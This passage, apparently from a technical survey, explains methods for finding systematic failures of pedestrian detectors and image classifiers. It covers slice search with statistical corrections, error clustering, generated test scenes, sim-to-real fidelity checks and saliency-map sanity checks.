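The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 3,675 slices would then have to pass at a level of about 0.0014%. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it misses many real weaknesses in small slices. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among the slices reported, so a tester accepts that a few in a list of 40 may be wrong. Slice Finder uses a third method, alpha-investing, which starts with a set amount of allowed error, uses some of it on each test, and regains some with each finding. This works well if the program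 first tests the slices most likely to be real weaknesses, as Slice Finder tries to do. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also orders its search this way, sorting its queue of candidate slices by p-value.

Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false findings unlikely in practice, because SliceLine sets a minimum slice size and reports only a few slices, which people then inspect. This seems too optimistic for a table with few errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues usually count a slice as weak if its error is at least 1.5 times the average. At an average miss rate of 2.76%, a slice of 100 pedestrians reaches this threshold with five misses, and a slice of that size with only average risk has five or more about one time in seven. Reporting only the worst slices doesn't help much, because the unluckiest slices rank highest.

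Video makes the problem worse. If 90 of the 100 rows in a slice come from near-identical frames of one missed pedestrian, the slice will look extremely weak. The tests treat the rows as independent, so their p-values will be far too small. Testers should count distinct people instead of boxes when they apply the minimum slice size.

The most reliable protection is to search one part of the data and confirm the results on another part, taken from different drives. If the search produces ten candidates, the confirmation has to correct for only ten tests. Each slice is then tested at the 0.5% significance level, and a real weakness is much more likely to be confirmed.

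### Metadata from a simulator or from another model

Few street datasets list detailed properties for each pedestrian. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes how researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS first obtained this information from a simulator. They modified CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to export the properties of the scene along with each image and its labels. They used the data to train a network that assigns a class to every pixel, then moved a pedestrian around a scene while keeping everything else the same. The network did better on nearby pedestrians, as expected, but its performance was not symmetric across the scene, so distance could not be the only factor. The researchers caution that poor results for one property may really come from several acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

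For real images, Gannamaneni and colleagues produce the metadata with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that measures how well a text fits an image. Their program cuts each pedestrian out of the image, compares the cut-out with texts for "young" and "adult", and records the better match. It does the same for gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. They choose these properties in advance, based on published descriptions of the operating conditions for automated driving, so every slice the search finds already has a description that a safety engineer can use.

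The experiments tested three models on pedestrians in street and railway images, searching single properties and pairs of properties. The average errors below are calculated from the reported gaps.

| Dataset and model | Average error | Worst of the top five slices | Corrected error in that slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, object detector | 5.7% | partly hidden, not blurry | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes, pixel classifier | 1.5% | adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
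| RailSem19, combined object and pixel model | 64.4% | young, dark skin | 100% |

Before the search, they removed pedestrians who occupy only a small area of the image. CLIP and human labellers both have trouble judging the age or clothing of these pedestrians. They are also usually farther away, and so less urgent for the car. Size also affects performance so strongly that it would dominate the list of slices. These are good reasons, but a search that excludes small pedestrians could easily miss the weakness on people in dark clothing beyond 30 metres.

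### How wrong metadata distorts a slice

Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 cut-outs for each value by hand to find out how often CLIP was right. On the railway images, 97% of the people recorded as adults were adults, but only 42% of those recorded as young were young. Wrong entries pull the error rate of a slice towards that of the other group.

Suppose a detector misses 40% of children and 10% of adults, and that CLIP's precision is the same as on the railway images. The miss rate is then 0.42 × 40% + 0.58 × 10%, or 22.6%, on the slice CLIP labels "young", and 0.97 × 10% + 0.03 × 40%, or 10.9%, on the slice it labels "adult". A tester who relied on these figures would underestimate the miss rate on children by almost half.

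If the precision is known, one can reverse the calculation. With p for the precision of "young", q for the precision of "adult", and e(young) and e(adult) for the measured miss rates,

corrected miss rate = (q × e(young) − (1 − p) × e(adult)) / (p + q − 1)

This gives (0.97 × 22.6% − 0.58 × 10.9%)/0.39, or 40%, which is the true rate. If p + q is 1, the metadata contain no information about age and the formula divides by zero. The program discards slices for which the denominator is close to zero.

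The correction is sensitive to its inputs. With only 60 checked cut-outs, the precision of 42% is uncertain by about six percentage points. If a tester entered a precision of 36%, the corrected miss rate would be 45%, and if they entered 48%, the miss rate would be 36%.

This sensitivity affects some of the published slices. The top five slices on BDD100k all include "not blurry", a label that was right for only 48% of the checked cut-outs, while "blurry" was right for 71%. The correction therefore divides by 0.19, which multiplies any difference between the two groups by about five. It would also be odd if the detector did worse on sharp images of people. The finding about partly hidden pedestrians is more credible because it relies on the dataset's own annotations for that property.

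The 100% error on the railway images is also doubtful. Gannamaneni and colleagues report that it is 46 percentage points worse than the average, which is 64% judging by their other slices. The formula therefore apparently gave an impossible 110%, which the program capped at 100%.

The formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are independent of the detector's. In practice, both probably make mistakes on the same dark or half-hidden figures. If the children CLIP mislabels as adults are mostly hidden ones, the children it labels correctly are easier to detect, and the corrected rate for children will be too low. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption does not always hold. They derived extra terms to account for this but left them out because estimating them would take too much human effort.

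The correction was still clearly useful where Gannamaneni and colleagues could check it. They ran an image classifier on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits that people have annotated for 40 properties. The classifier should have labelled every image "person", but it often chose "artifact", especially when someone wore a hat. It was wrong for 69% of women in hats. The search estimated this error rate at 38% without the correction and 61% with it. For six of the seven top slices, the corrected estimate was too high. For people in hats without a beard, for example, it was 69%, while the true rate was 51%. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That's reasonable when choosing what to investigate, but an overestimate could lead a developer to spend a limited budget on the wrong slice and leave a more serious failure unrepaired.

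### Clustering errors and describing the clusters

Clustering looks for groups of failures without requiring a list of properties. A program takes each image's embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent it, and looks for regions where the model fails on many of the images.

*The Spotlight* (2021) uses embeddings from the last layers of the model under test. It moves a bell-shaped weighting through the embedding space to find where the average loss is highest, while requiring that the weighting cover enough images. *Domino* (2022) uses CLIP's embeddings and fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, grouping images that are similar both in content and in how the model got them wrong. Because CLIP embeds text in the same space as images, Domino can also choose a phrase that fits each cluster, whereas users of Spotlight have to look at the images and work out what they share.

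Gannamaneni and colleagues ran both programs on the celebrity portraits and compared the top cluster of each with the five worst slices according to the human annotations. They measured overlap as IoU, but counted images instead of pixels. Domino's top cluster had an overlap of at most 0.24 with any of the five, and Spotlight's at most 0.32. Domino put 64% of all failures into one cluster, with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person", which is no help in collecting better training data.

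This comparison favours searching on metadata, because a cluster that captured a real weakness outside the annotated list would have a low overlap. Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that the clusters may contain such weaknesses, but when they inspected sample images from the top clusters, they could not tell which combination of properties distinguished those images.

### Tests with planted blind spots

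It's hard to judge a search for a model's weaknesses when nobody knows all of them. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* by training networks to have known weaknesses. They generated simple images of coloured shapes and trained networks to decide whether an image contained a square. For certain combinations of features, such as a square together with a circle, they deliberately mislabelled the training images. The networks learned these mistakes almost perfectly and had about 99% accuracy on everything else, so the researchers knew every blind spot.

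They built 100 such cases with one to three blind spots each and ran four clustering methods on them, each returning up to ten groups per case. A group counted as belonging to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images came from it, and a method counted as finding a blind spot if the groups belonging to it together covered at least 80% of its images. They then repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large public dataset, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

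| Method | Blind spots found, simple shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot, compresses the embeddings to two dimensions before clustering them. Even PlaneSpot found fewer than half of the planted blind spots in photographs, despite the easier thresholds. All four methods did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. On photographs, all four were also worse at finding narrowly defined blind spots. Both problems are likely to arise with a pedestrian detector, which probably has many narrow weaknesses.

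On the simple shapes, the share of groups that were false ranged from 2% for PlaneSpot to 9% for Spotlight, not counting cases where a method found nothing. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate this rate for photographs, because models for photographs may also have natural blind spots. They also leave open whether blind spots created with wrong labels resemble natural ones. A network that has learned to give the wrong answer for a whole group may be easier to detect than one that fails on 20% of it.

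### Whether people draw correct conclusions

A cluster is useful only if someone can describe it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model was a network that lists the objects in a photograph. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw of the model's errors, and the students did not know which.

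The researchers then searched for photographs matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 matched enough photographs to check. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant, so the study does not show that PlaneSpot helps.

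Developers often trust a group because its images obviously have something in common. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.06) between how many images fitted a description and whether it was correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

Because clustering programs select for errors, they can make a model seem to fail on a kind of image it usually handles correctly. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people carrying umbrellas. A clustering program may put the missed 10% into one group, and anyone who looks at that group will conclude that umbrellas are the problem. To check this, a tester has to gather images of people with umbrellas regardless of whether the detector found them.

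People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each group. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and each gave a different one for 30%. The students had no special knowledge of the photographs, and experienced test engineers may do better on street scenes. Even so, a description in a safety case should come with the miss rate on new images that fit it.

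### Slices proposed by language models

More recent methods put the description first. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods that work with object detectors. HiBug2 uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to write tags for each object, then searches for combinations of tags associated with errors. VISLIX clusters the image regions around objects and uses a language model to summarise each cluster for an expert. Zhang and colleagues argue that lists of tags express relations poorly, such as whether a pedestrian is partly hidden by a car or by another person.

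GH-ESD describes possible weaknesses in whole sentences. A language model generates some of them from situations that are generally difficult for the task, and others from a vision-language model's descriptions of objects in a sample of the images. The vision-language model then receives each object with each sentence and answers yes or no to whether they match. The relative strength of the two answers gives a matching score between 0 and 1. If a sentence describes a real weakness, errors should become more frequent as the score rises.

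To check this, GH-ESD sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the sentence if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. This test looks easy to pass by chance. Suppose a window contains five pedestrians with evenly spaced scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector misses only the last one. The slope is then 20, a hundred times the threshold. Whether this happens in practice depends on the window width, and Zhang and colleagues report stable results over a broad range of settings. They also offer a stricter alternative based on rank correlation and a significance test, which seems the better choice for a safety case.

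Zhang and colleagues evaluated GH-ESD on a new benchmark of more than 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and defined 21 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours on this set and a similar one for segmentation. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 (usually the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a slice that belong to it) of 0.73, against 0.63 for the baseline. For every object outside the defined slices, they replaced the detectors' outputs with the correct answers. The benchmark therefore contains no isolated errors that could mislead the search, and results on a real detector are likely to be worse.

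### Weaknesses the search cannot reach

*The Spotlight* acknowledges that its method can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none. The same is true of every method here. If the test set has no wheelchair users, no search or clustering will find a weakness on them, and if it has only five, they will fall below almost any minimum group size.

Metadata searches are also limited to the listed properties. Gannamaneni and colleagues look only at missed pedestrians, because a detector can mistake almost anything for a person, so a list of properties for false alarms would have to describe nearly every object in the street. Clustering is better suited to false alarms because it can group the objects that triggered them, such as bins and signposts, without needing a list.

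A developer can combine the two approaches by searching the metadata first, then clustering the failures that the confirmed slices don't account for. If people can describe what the images in a cluster have in common, the developer can add that property to the metadata and search again. When there are too few real images to check a suspected weakness, testers can also generate more.

Finding a weak slice does not identify the cause of the failures. Skin colour and clothing colour both appear among the weak slices on BDD100k or Cityscapes, and Gannamaneni and colleagues note that these datasets contain many night or grey scenes. The cause may therefore be low contrast between a person and the background, which would also affect a light-skinned person in a grey coat. Testers can check this by comparing pedestrians with similar contrast, or by examining which features the network responds to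 internally. If dark-skinned and light-skinned pedestrians with similar contrast are missed at the same rate, the developers should collect low-contrast images of all kinds of people.

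## Generating scenes that make the model fail

Recordings almost never show a child running out between parked cars at night, and nobody can stage that scene with a real child and a moving car. Waiting for it to happen would take too long. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, notes that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to human drivers'.

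Testers therefore create such scenes on a computer. They can also change one thing at a time, such as changing a pedestrian's coat from pale to dark, to help find the cause of a known weakness. The simulator supplies the bounding boxes, so nobody has to draw them by hand.

### Changing real images

Metamorphic testing starts from a real image and changes it in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct answer.

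1. Run the detector on the original image.
2. State a rule, called a metamorphic relation, that links the correct answers before and after the change. Light rain should leave every box where it was. Mirroring an image should mirror the boxes, so if the image is 1,000 pixels wide, a box that spans pixels 100 to 140 should move to pixels 860 to 900.
3. Change the image and run the detector again.
4. Report a failure if the two outputs break the rule.

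Like comparing several models, this method needs no labels, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in both images. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes how Ayerdi and colleagues applied the same idea to a whole vehicle in a simulator. For instance, a car that stops for a pedestrian in dry weather should also stop in light rain.

A relation holds only up to a point, since heavy enough fog hides a pedestrian from anyone. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to judge images from five test generators, including the coverage-guided program of Pei and colleagues. On photographs of house numbers, people recognised a house number in 77% of that program's images, and 79% of those still showed the original digit. About four in ten of the errors the program reported were therefore not errors of the network.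 Some of the program's brightness changes left the image almost completely white or black.

Testers can reduce this problem by first finding the heaviest fog in which people still see every pedestrian, then using only lighter fog. But this keeps the tests close to the original images, and adding fog can't put new people or objects in the scene, such as a running child on an empty street.

### Searching a simulated scene

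A driving simulator can add the child, but it is hard to choose among the huge number of possible scenes. A search program uses the detector's response to each scene to choose the next one. The loop below searches for scenes of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. It is adapted from the loop that *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used for image classifiers.

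1. Choose the scene parameters and their limits, here a distance of 10 to 40 metres, a sun 0 to 60 degrees above the horizon, and visibility of 100 to 1,000 metres.
2. Render a scene and compute a score to minimise. Take the detector's highest confidence among boxes that match the pedestrian, and subtract the threshold of 0.5 below which it discards boxes. A negative score is a miss.
3. Keep the scenes with the lowest scores, mix their parameter values, and add small random changes within the limits. If the best score has not improved, double the size of the changes.
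4. Stop when a score falls below zero or after 250 rounds.

A short search might go like this:

| Scene | Round | Distance | Sun | Visibility | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 m | 30° | 500 m | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| A | 1 | 20 m | 22° | 500 m | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 24 m | 30° | 400 m | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| C | 1 | 17 m | 33° | 500 m | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| D | 1 | 20 m | 30° | 250 m | 0.81 | 0.31 |
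| E | 2 | 25 m | 27° | 240 m | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| F | 2 | 23 m | 31° | 260 m | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| G | 3 | 27 m | 21° | 220 m | 0.46 | −0.04 |

After round 1, the program keeps scenes B and D. Scene E combines B's distance with D's sun and visibility, each slightly changed. Scene G is a miss, so the search stops. Maryam and colleagues used 25 candidates per round and kept the best 10.

The search works because the detector's confidence falls gradually before the miss. If confidence were 0.93 for every coat except one with a particular pattern, and zero for that one, the program would have no changes in score to follow and would find that coat only by luck. One miss is also little evidence of how large the problem is. The tester should render perhaps 100 scenes close to G to see whether the detector fails on most of them or only on G, and should rerun G because some simulators give different results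 when the same test runs twice.

### Images from text and from recorded drives

A simulator can only show objects that someone has modelled, whereas a text-to-image model can draw almost anything from a written description, called a prompt. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) made early use of such a model to search systematically for weaknesses, testing five image classifiers on minivans.

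1. They listed values for viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations.
2. They chose 1,230 of these that together contain every combination of any three properties.
3. They turned each one into a prompt and had the model Stable Diffusion draw 16 images of it.
4. They ran the classifiers on the images and ranked the prompts by the median probability of a chosen wrong class, such as snowplow.

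One of the worst prompts described a small orange minivan, seen from behind, in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 misclassified 300 of 1,000 such images as snowplows, although it consistently recognized the minivans when only one property changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and photographed in snow, and that the rear view doesn't show that the plow is missing. The example strengthens the case for testing more than pairs of conditions, at least for classifiers.

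The generator may also draw the wrong thing, in which case the classifier's correct answer is counted as an error. Metzen and colleagues used the median so that a few bad images could not decide the result, and they gave the word "minivan" more weight in the prompt. They acknowledge that if most images for a prompt are wrong, the method will report a weakness that does not exist, and that only a person checking the images could reliably notice. The method will also miss any weakness on wheelchair users if the generator cannot draw them properly.

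Maryam and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong when a program searches for errors. Their program altered the latent vector, the list of numbers from which a generator draws an image, until a classifier failed. Two people then judged each image. With Stable Diffusion and larger alterations, the results were:

| Intended image | Images the classifier got wrong | Valid, according to both people | Also still showed the intended class |
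|---|---|---|---|
| House number | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only four of the 95 apparent failures on house numbers were real. False failures are more common in a search than among images drawn at random, because turning a 3 into an 8 is an easy way to make a classifier stop outputting "3". Automatic filters cannot yet replace human checks. Riccio and Tonella tried two filters that flag images unlike the training data, and on varied photographs both accepted every image, including some that people could not make sense of.

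Adding generated objects to real photographs keeps more of the scene real than generating the whole image. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) painted more than 7,100 generated objects into street photographs and tested detectors that take the names of the objects to look for as text. Average precision fell to 19% and average recall to 33% when generated objects replaced the real ones. The detectors may be weak on unusual obstacles, or the generated objects may look wrong in a way that no real obstacle would, and the drop alone does not show which.

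Other generators learn from recorded drives. *UniSim* (2023) turns a recording into a simulation that a tester can replay from a different position, such as half a metre or two metres further left. The simulation is closed-loop, so the car's actions change what its sensors receive next. Adding these shifted views to real training data gave a better detector than real data alone. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) renders views of a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular place, and pairs them with real frames to train a generator that makes the renderings look real. Because the scene's layout comes from the twin, testers have much more control over it than with a text prompt.

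### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

The detector fails in Scene G, but the car may well stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop. The pedestrian is 27 metres away, so the detector has another 15 metres in which to find them, or about 21 images at 20 images per second. Radar or lidar may also find the pedestrian, since many driving systems combine several sensors before planning a path, as *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* describes. If the pedestrian steps out 13 metres ahead instead, two missed images in a row are enough to make a collision unavoidable.

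To find out which missed detections matter, a tester has to simulate the whole vehicle. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) does this without rendering images. It replaces the detector with a perception error model, which predicts from a few properties of the scene whether the real detector would detect an object.

1. They ran a detector on real street images and recorded which of 37,498 labelled obstacles it found.
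2. They described each obstacle by 14 numbers for its type, occlusion, position and rotation.
3. They trained a small network to predict the probability of detection from these numbers.
4. At each step of the simulation, the small network supplied a probability, such as 98%, and a random draw decided whether the car "saw" the obstacle.

The simulated scenes do not have to look real, because the errors come from real images. Each simulation also takes much less compute without rendering.

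In the test, a car follows another at 70 km/h and has to brake when the car in front stops abruptly. It crashes only if its detector misses the car in front in many consecutive images. In the paper's illustration, a detector that is right 99% of the time has a probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, of missing an obstacle in 20 consecutive images. The detector in the experiment was less extreme, but 10,000 ordinary simulations still produced no crash.

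Adaptive sampling makes crashes more frequent in simulation, then corrects the estimated crash rate for this change. Innes and Ramamoorthy ran 100 simulations, picked out those that came closest to a crash, and changed the detection probabilities to make similar runs more likely. After ten rounds, 52 of 100 simulations ended in a crash. The altered detector worked almost normally at a distance and missed the other car mainly when it was close. To recover the real crash rate, they weighted each crash by its probability under the real detector divided by its probability under the altered one, so crashes that the alteration made much more likely count for less. A miss with a real probability of 1% and an altered probability of 50% contributes a factor of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, to this weight.

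The adaptive method gave a rough crash probability estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ over ten repetitions. It used about 1,200 simulations, including 100 to set up the sampler, while ordinary sampling would need about 200 trillion to produce one crash at that rate. Giving the detector a 50% chance of a miss everywhere produced more crashes, 77 in 100, but an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Most of those crashes included many unrelated misses that the real detector would almost never make.

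The saving in effort is impressive, but I would not expect the probability itself to hold on a real road.

The simulation draws each miss independently given the 14 numbers, but a real detector that misses an object in one image is likely to miss it in the next for the same reason. Suppose one car in 10,000 has an unusual shape that none of the 14 numbers describes, and the detector misses it in every image. The crash probability is then at least 10⁻⁴, some 20 billion times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their numbers leave out factors such as weather and time of day, and that their model cannot produce false alarms. The method is more convincing as a way to find the distances at which misses are dangerous.

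### Whether synthetic failures also occur on real images

Perception error models avoid synthetic images, but the other methods depend on them. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, a simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence because real failures don't show up in it, while one that is harder, or just odd, creates false alarms, so developers spend time on failures that would never happen on the road. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a 2026 overview, traces the gap between synthetic and real images to differences in the appearance of objects, the environment, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene.

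Metzen and colleagues checked their snowplow finding on 16 real photographs that matched the prompt. The classifiers mistook between six and eight of them for snowplows, so the weakness was real, but the error rates differed from those on the generated images. VGG16 failed on 25% of the generated images and eight of the 16 photographs, while ConvNeXt-B failed on only 1% of the generated images and six of the photographs. The sample of photographs was small and not random, but a true error rate of 1% would almost never produce six errors in 16, so the generated images understated ConvNeXt-B's weakness.

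Better-looking images do not necessarily help. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained classifiers on the output of different generators. Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 79.6% accurate on generated test images and 45.5% accurate on real ones. For the newer generator Qwen, the figures were 97.9% and 9.9%, probably because its images are more stereotyped, which makes the classes easier to tell apart. This experiment concerns training, but stereotyped pedestrians would also make a test easy. Metzen and colleagues likewise got better results from an older version of Stable Diffusion than from two newer ones, because it followed the prompts more closely.

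Conventional simulators also have problems. *Mind the Gap!* cites work by Borg and colleagues in which two simulators often gave different results for the same tests. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compared digital twins of two road sites with real lidar data. The twins contained no walking pedestrians, their frames had about 220,000 points instead of the real data's 50,000, their objects were too small and too sparse, and one twin was misaligned with the real sensor. A tester can find differences like these with simple counts before running any detector.

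### Checking fidelity

A tester needs to know whether the detector treats a real image and its synthetic copy alike, but most image-quality measures only compare how the two look. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) pairs each real object with its synthetic copy, computes the IoU of the detector's best box for each, and averages the absolute differences. If the detector reaches an IoU of 0.8 on a real rock and 0.5 on its copy, the difference is 0.3. The paper compares two ways of rendering rocks in a moon-like landscape and finds average differences of 0.23 and 0.32, so the first was closer to reality. Even 0.23 is large when a threshold of 0.5 separates a match from a miss. The absolute value also hides whether the detector did better on the real or the synthetic objects, so a tester can't use it to predict whether synthetic tests will give false confidence or false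 alarms.

Such comparisons of detector performance mean little for synthetic images that have no similar real image. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) therefore first measures how much the synthetic and real sets overlap in content.

Even when a model gives the same output for a real image and a generated version of it, the reasons may differ. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 real street images with versions from ten generators, using one model that steers, one that marks the drivable road and one that marks lane lines. For each image, the researchers searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change form a map of what the output depends on. For example, the map might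 lie on the road for the real image but partly on the sky for the generated one.

On 60 more image pairs from two other scenes, agreement between the outputs was almost uncorrelated with agreement between the maps (correlations between −0.07 and −0.02). The maps are a fragile measure, since computing them with a different method changed the ranking of the generators for two of the three models. But the outputs alone give cause for concern. With the plainest generator, the road areas that the model marked in the real and generated images had an average IoU of only 0.38. The best value, 0.58, came from a generator whose images were so poor that Safaei and colleagues classed it as a failure.

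Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 compare simulation with reality directly, but only 12 examine how realistic simulated pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are.

### Testing one generator against real scenes

For a given generator and detector, a paired experiment would show how closely misses on synthetic scenes match misses on real ones. Researchers would take 2,000 real pedestrians, build a synthetic copy of each scene before looking at any detector output, and run the detector on both. Suppose it misses 100 of the real pedestrians and 120 of the copies, with 70 pedestrians missed in both versions. Then 58% of the synthetic misses are also real misses, and the copies reproduce 70% of the real misses. If the real and synthetic misses were independent, only about six pedestrians would be missed in both versions.

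Researchers should not expect a detector to miss exactly the same pedestrians in real photographs and their synthetic copies, because it can also miss a pedestrian in one photograph and find them in another taken a moment later. They should therefore also run it on a second real photograph of each scene. Suppose the detector missed 100 pedestrians in the original photographs. If it misses 80 of them again in the second photographs and 70 in the synthetic copies, a miss on a generated image is nearly as good a reason for concern as a miss on a real one. If it misses only ten in the copies, the generator is of little use for finding this detector's failures.

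Researchers should also report the results separately for night, rain and partly hidden pedestrians. The scenes testers most need to generate have no real counterpart in the recordings, but researchers can stage some of them. For example, they can put a child-sized dummy on a closed track at night, photograph it from a moving car, and check whether the model makes the same misses on the generated version.

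## Inspecting the concepts the model has learned

If a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings and every pedestrian in the available images is on one, this reliance causes no test failures to group or investigate. The tester therefore has to find out what the detector's output depends on.

In principle, a tester could discover from the outside that the detector relies on the stripes, by removing them from the images and running the detector again. But an image contains too many features to try removing them all. Looking inside the network helps the tester decide which ones to try.

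### Heatmaps and the horse photographs

A heatmap colours each pixel by its influence on one output of the network. For a detector, the tester must first choose the output, such as the confidence that a given box contains a person, or the position of that box's left edge. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of this output with respect to the pixels. Pei and colleagues used such gradients to alter images.

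Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output itself among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. In its simplest form, each neuron passes its share back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If a neuron's share is 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. With R_p for the share that finally reaches pixel p and f(x) for the network's output on image x,

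Σ R_p = f(x)

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to find the classic example of an accidental cue. They examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public dataset of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image's features statistically. Both recognised horses well. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, but the older classifier's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag that nobody had noticed. The older classifier could no longer recognise the horse when the researchers cut out the tag, and its output changed from car to horse when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari.

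The deep network also relied on an accidental cue. It accepts only square images, so the developers had padded the others at the edges. This padding was mostly plain blue on pictures of aeroplanes, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, but found it with a program that clusters heatmaps so that a person has to look at only a few examples from each group. For the older classifier's horses, the groups were horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, and the source tag in upright and in wide pictures.

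In both cases a heatmap suggested the problem and changing the image confirmed it. A tester who suspects that the model relies on zebra crossings could paint over the stripes, then paint over an equally large patch of plain road in the same images, and compare the miss rates. The second change shows how much of the effect comes from the painting itself.

### Whether a heatmap depends on the model

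A heatmap can look convincing without explaining anything about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using the network at all. They proposed two tests. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Either way, the resulting network lacks what a normally trained one learns about the objects, so its heatmaps should look different.

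Plain gradients and GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were random. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients while the image fades in from a blank one, gave a mixed result. The values in its map changed a great deal, but the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network. Someone who looked only at the map might conclude that a network with random weights was basing its output on the bird.

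Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the tests on three detectors. For the test with random weights, they judged heatmaps for 15 detections by eye and scored how clearly they changed, with 7 as the best score:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
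| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation does well on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from the plain gradient only in networks that clip negative sums to zero, and this detector doesn't clip them. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the heatmap method. Fifteen detections judged by eye are weak evidence for a general claim, but they do show that a tester can't rely on results from someone else's network. Testers can repeat the experiment on their own detector with little effort by randomising its weights.

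Yona and colleagues, in a reply described by Padmanabhan and colleagues, defend heatmaps by arguing that the test results depend on the choice of images. When they combined several objects in one image, guided backpropagation passed the tests. But a method that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels, because the tests show only that the heatmap depends on the network in some way.

Even an accurate heatmap shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network recognised in them. If it highlights the lower half of a pedestrian, the detector may have responded to the legs, the colour of the trousers or the stripes visible between the feet.

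### Training a concept detector

Concept analysis looks for a human concept, such as "leg", in the activity of a layer. Each layer of an image network outputs a grid, and each position in the grid holds one number from each filter. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) train a small concept detector on these numbers.

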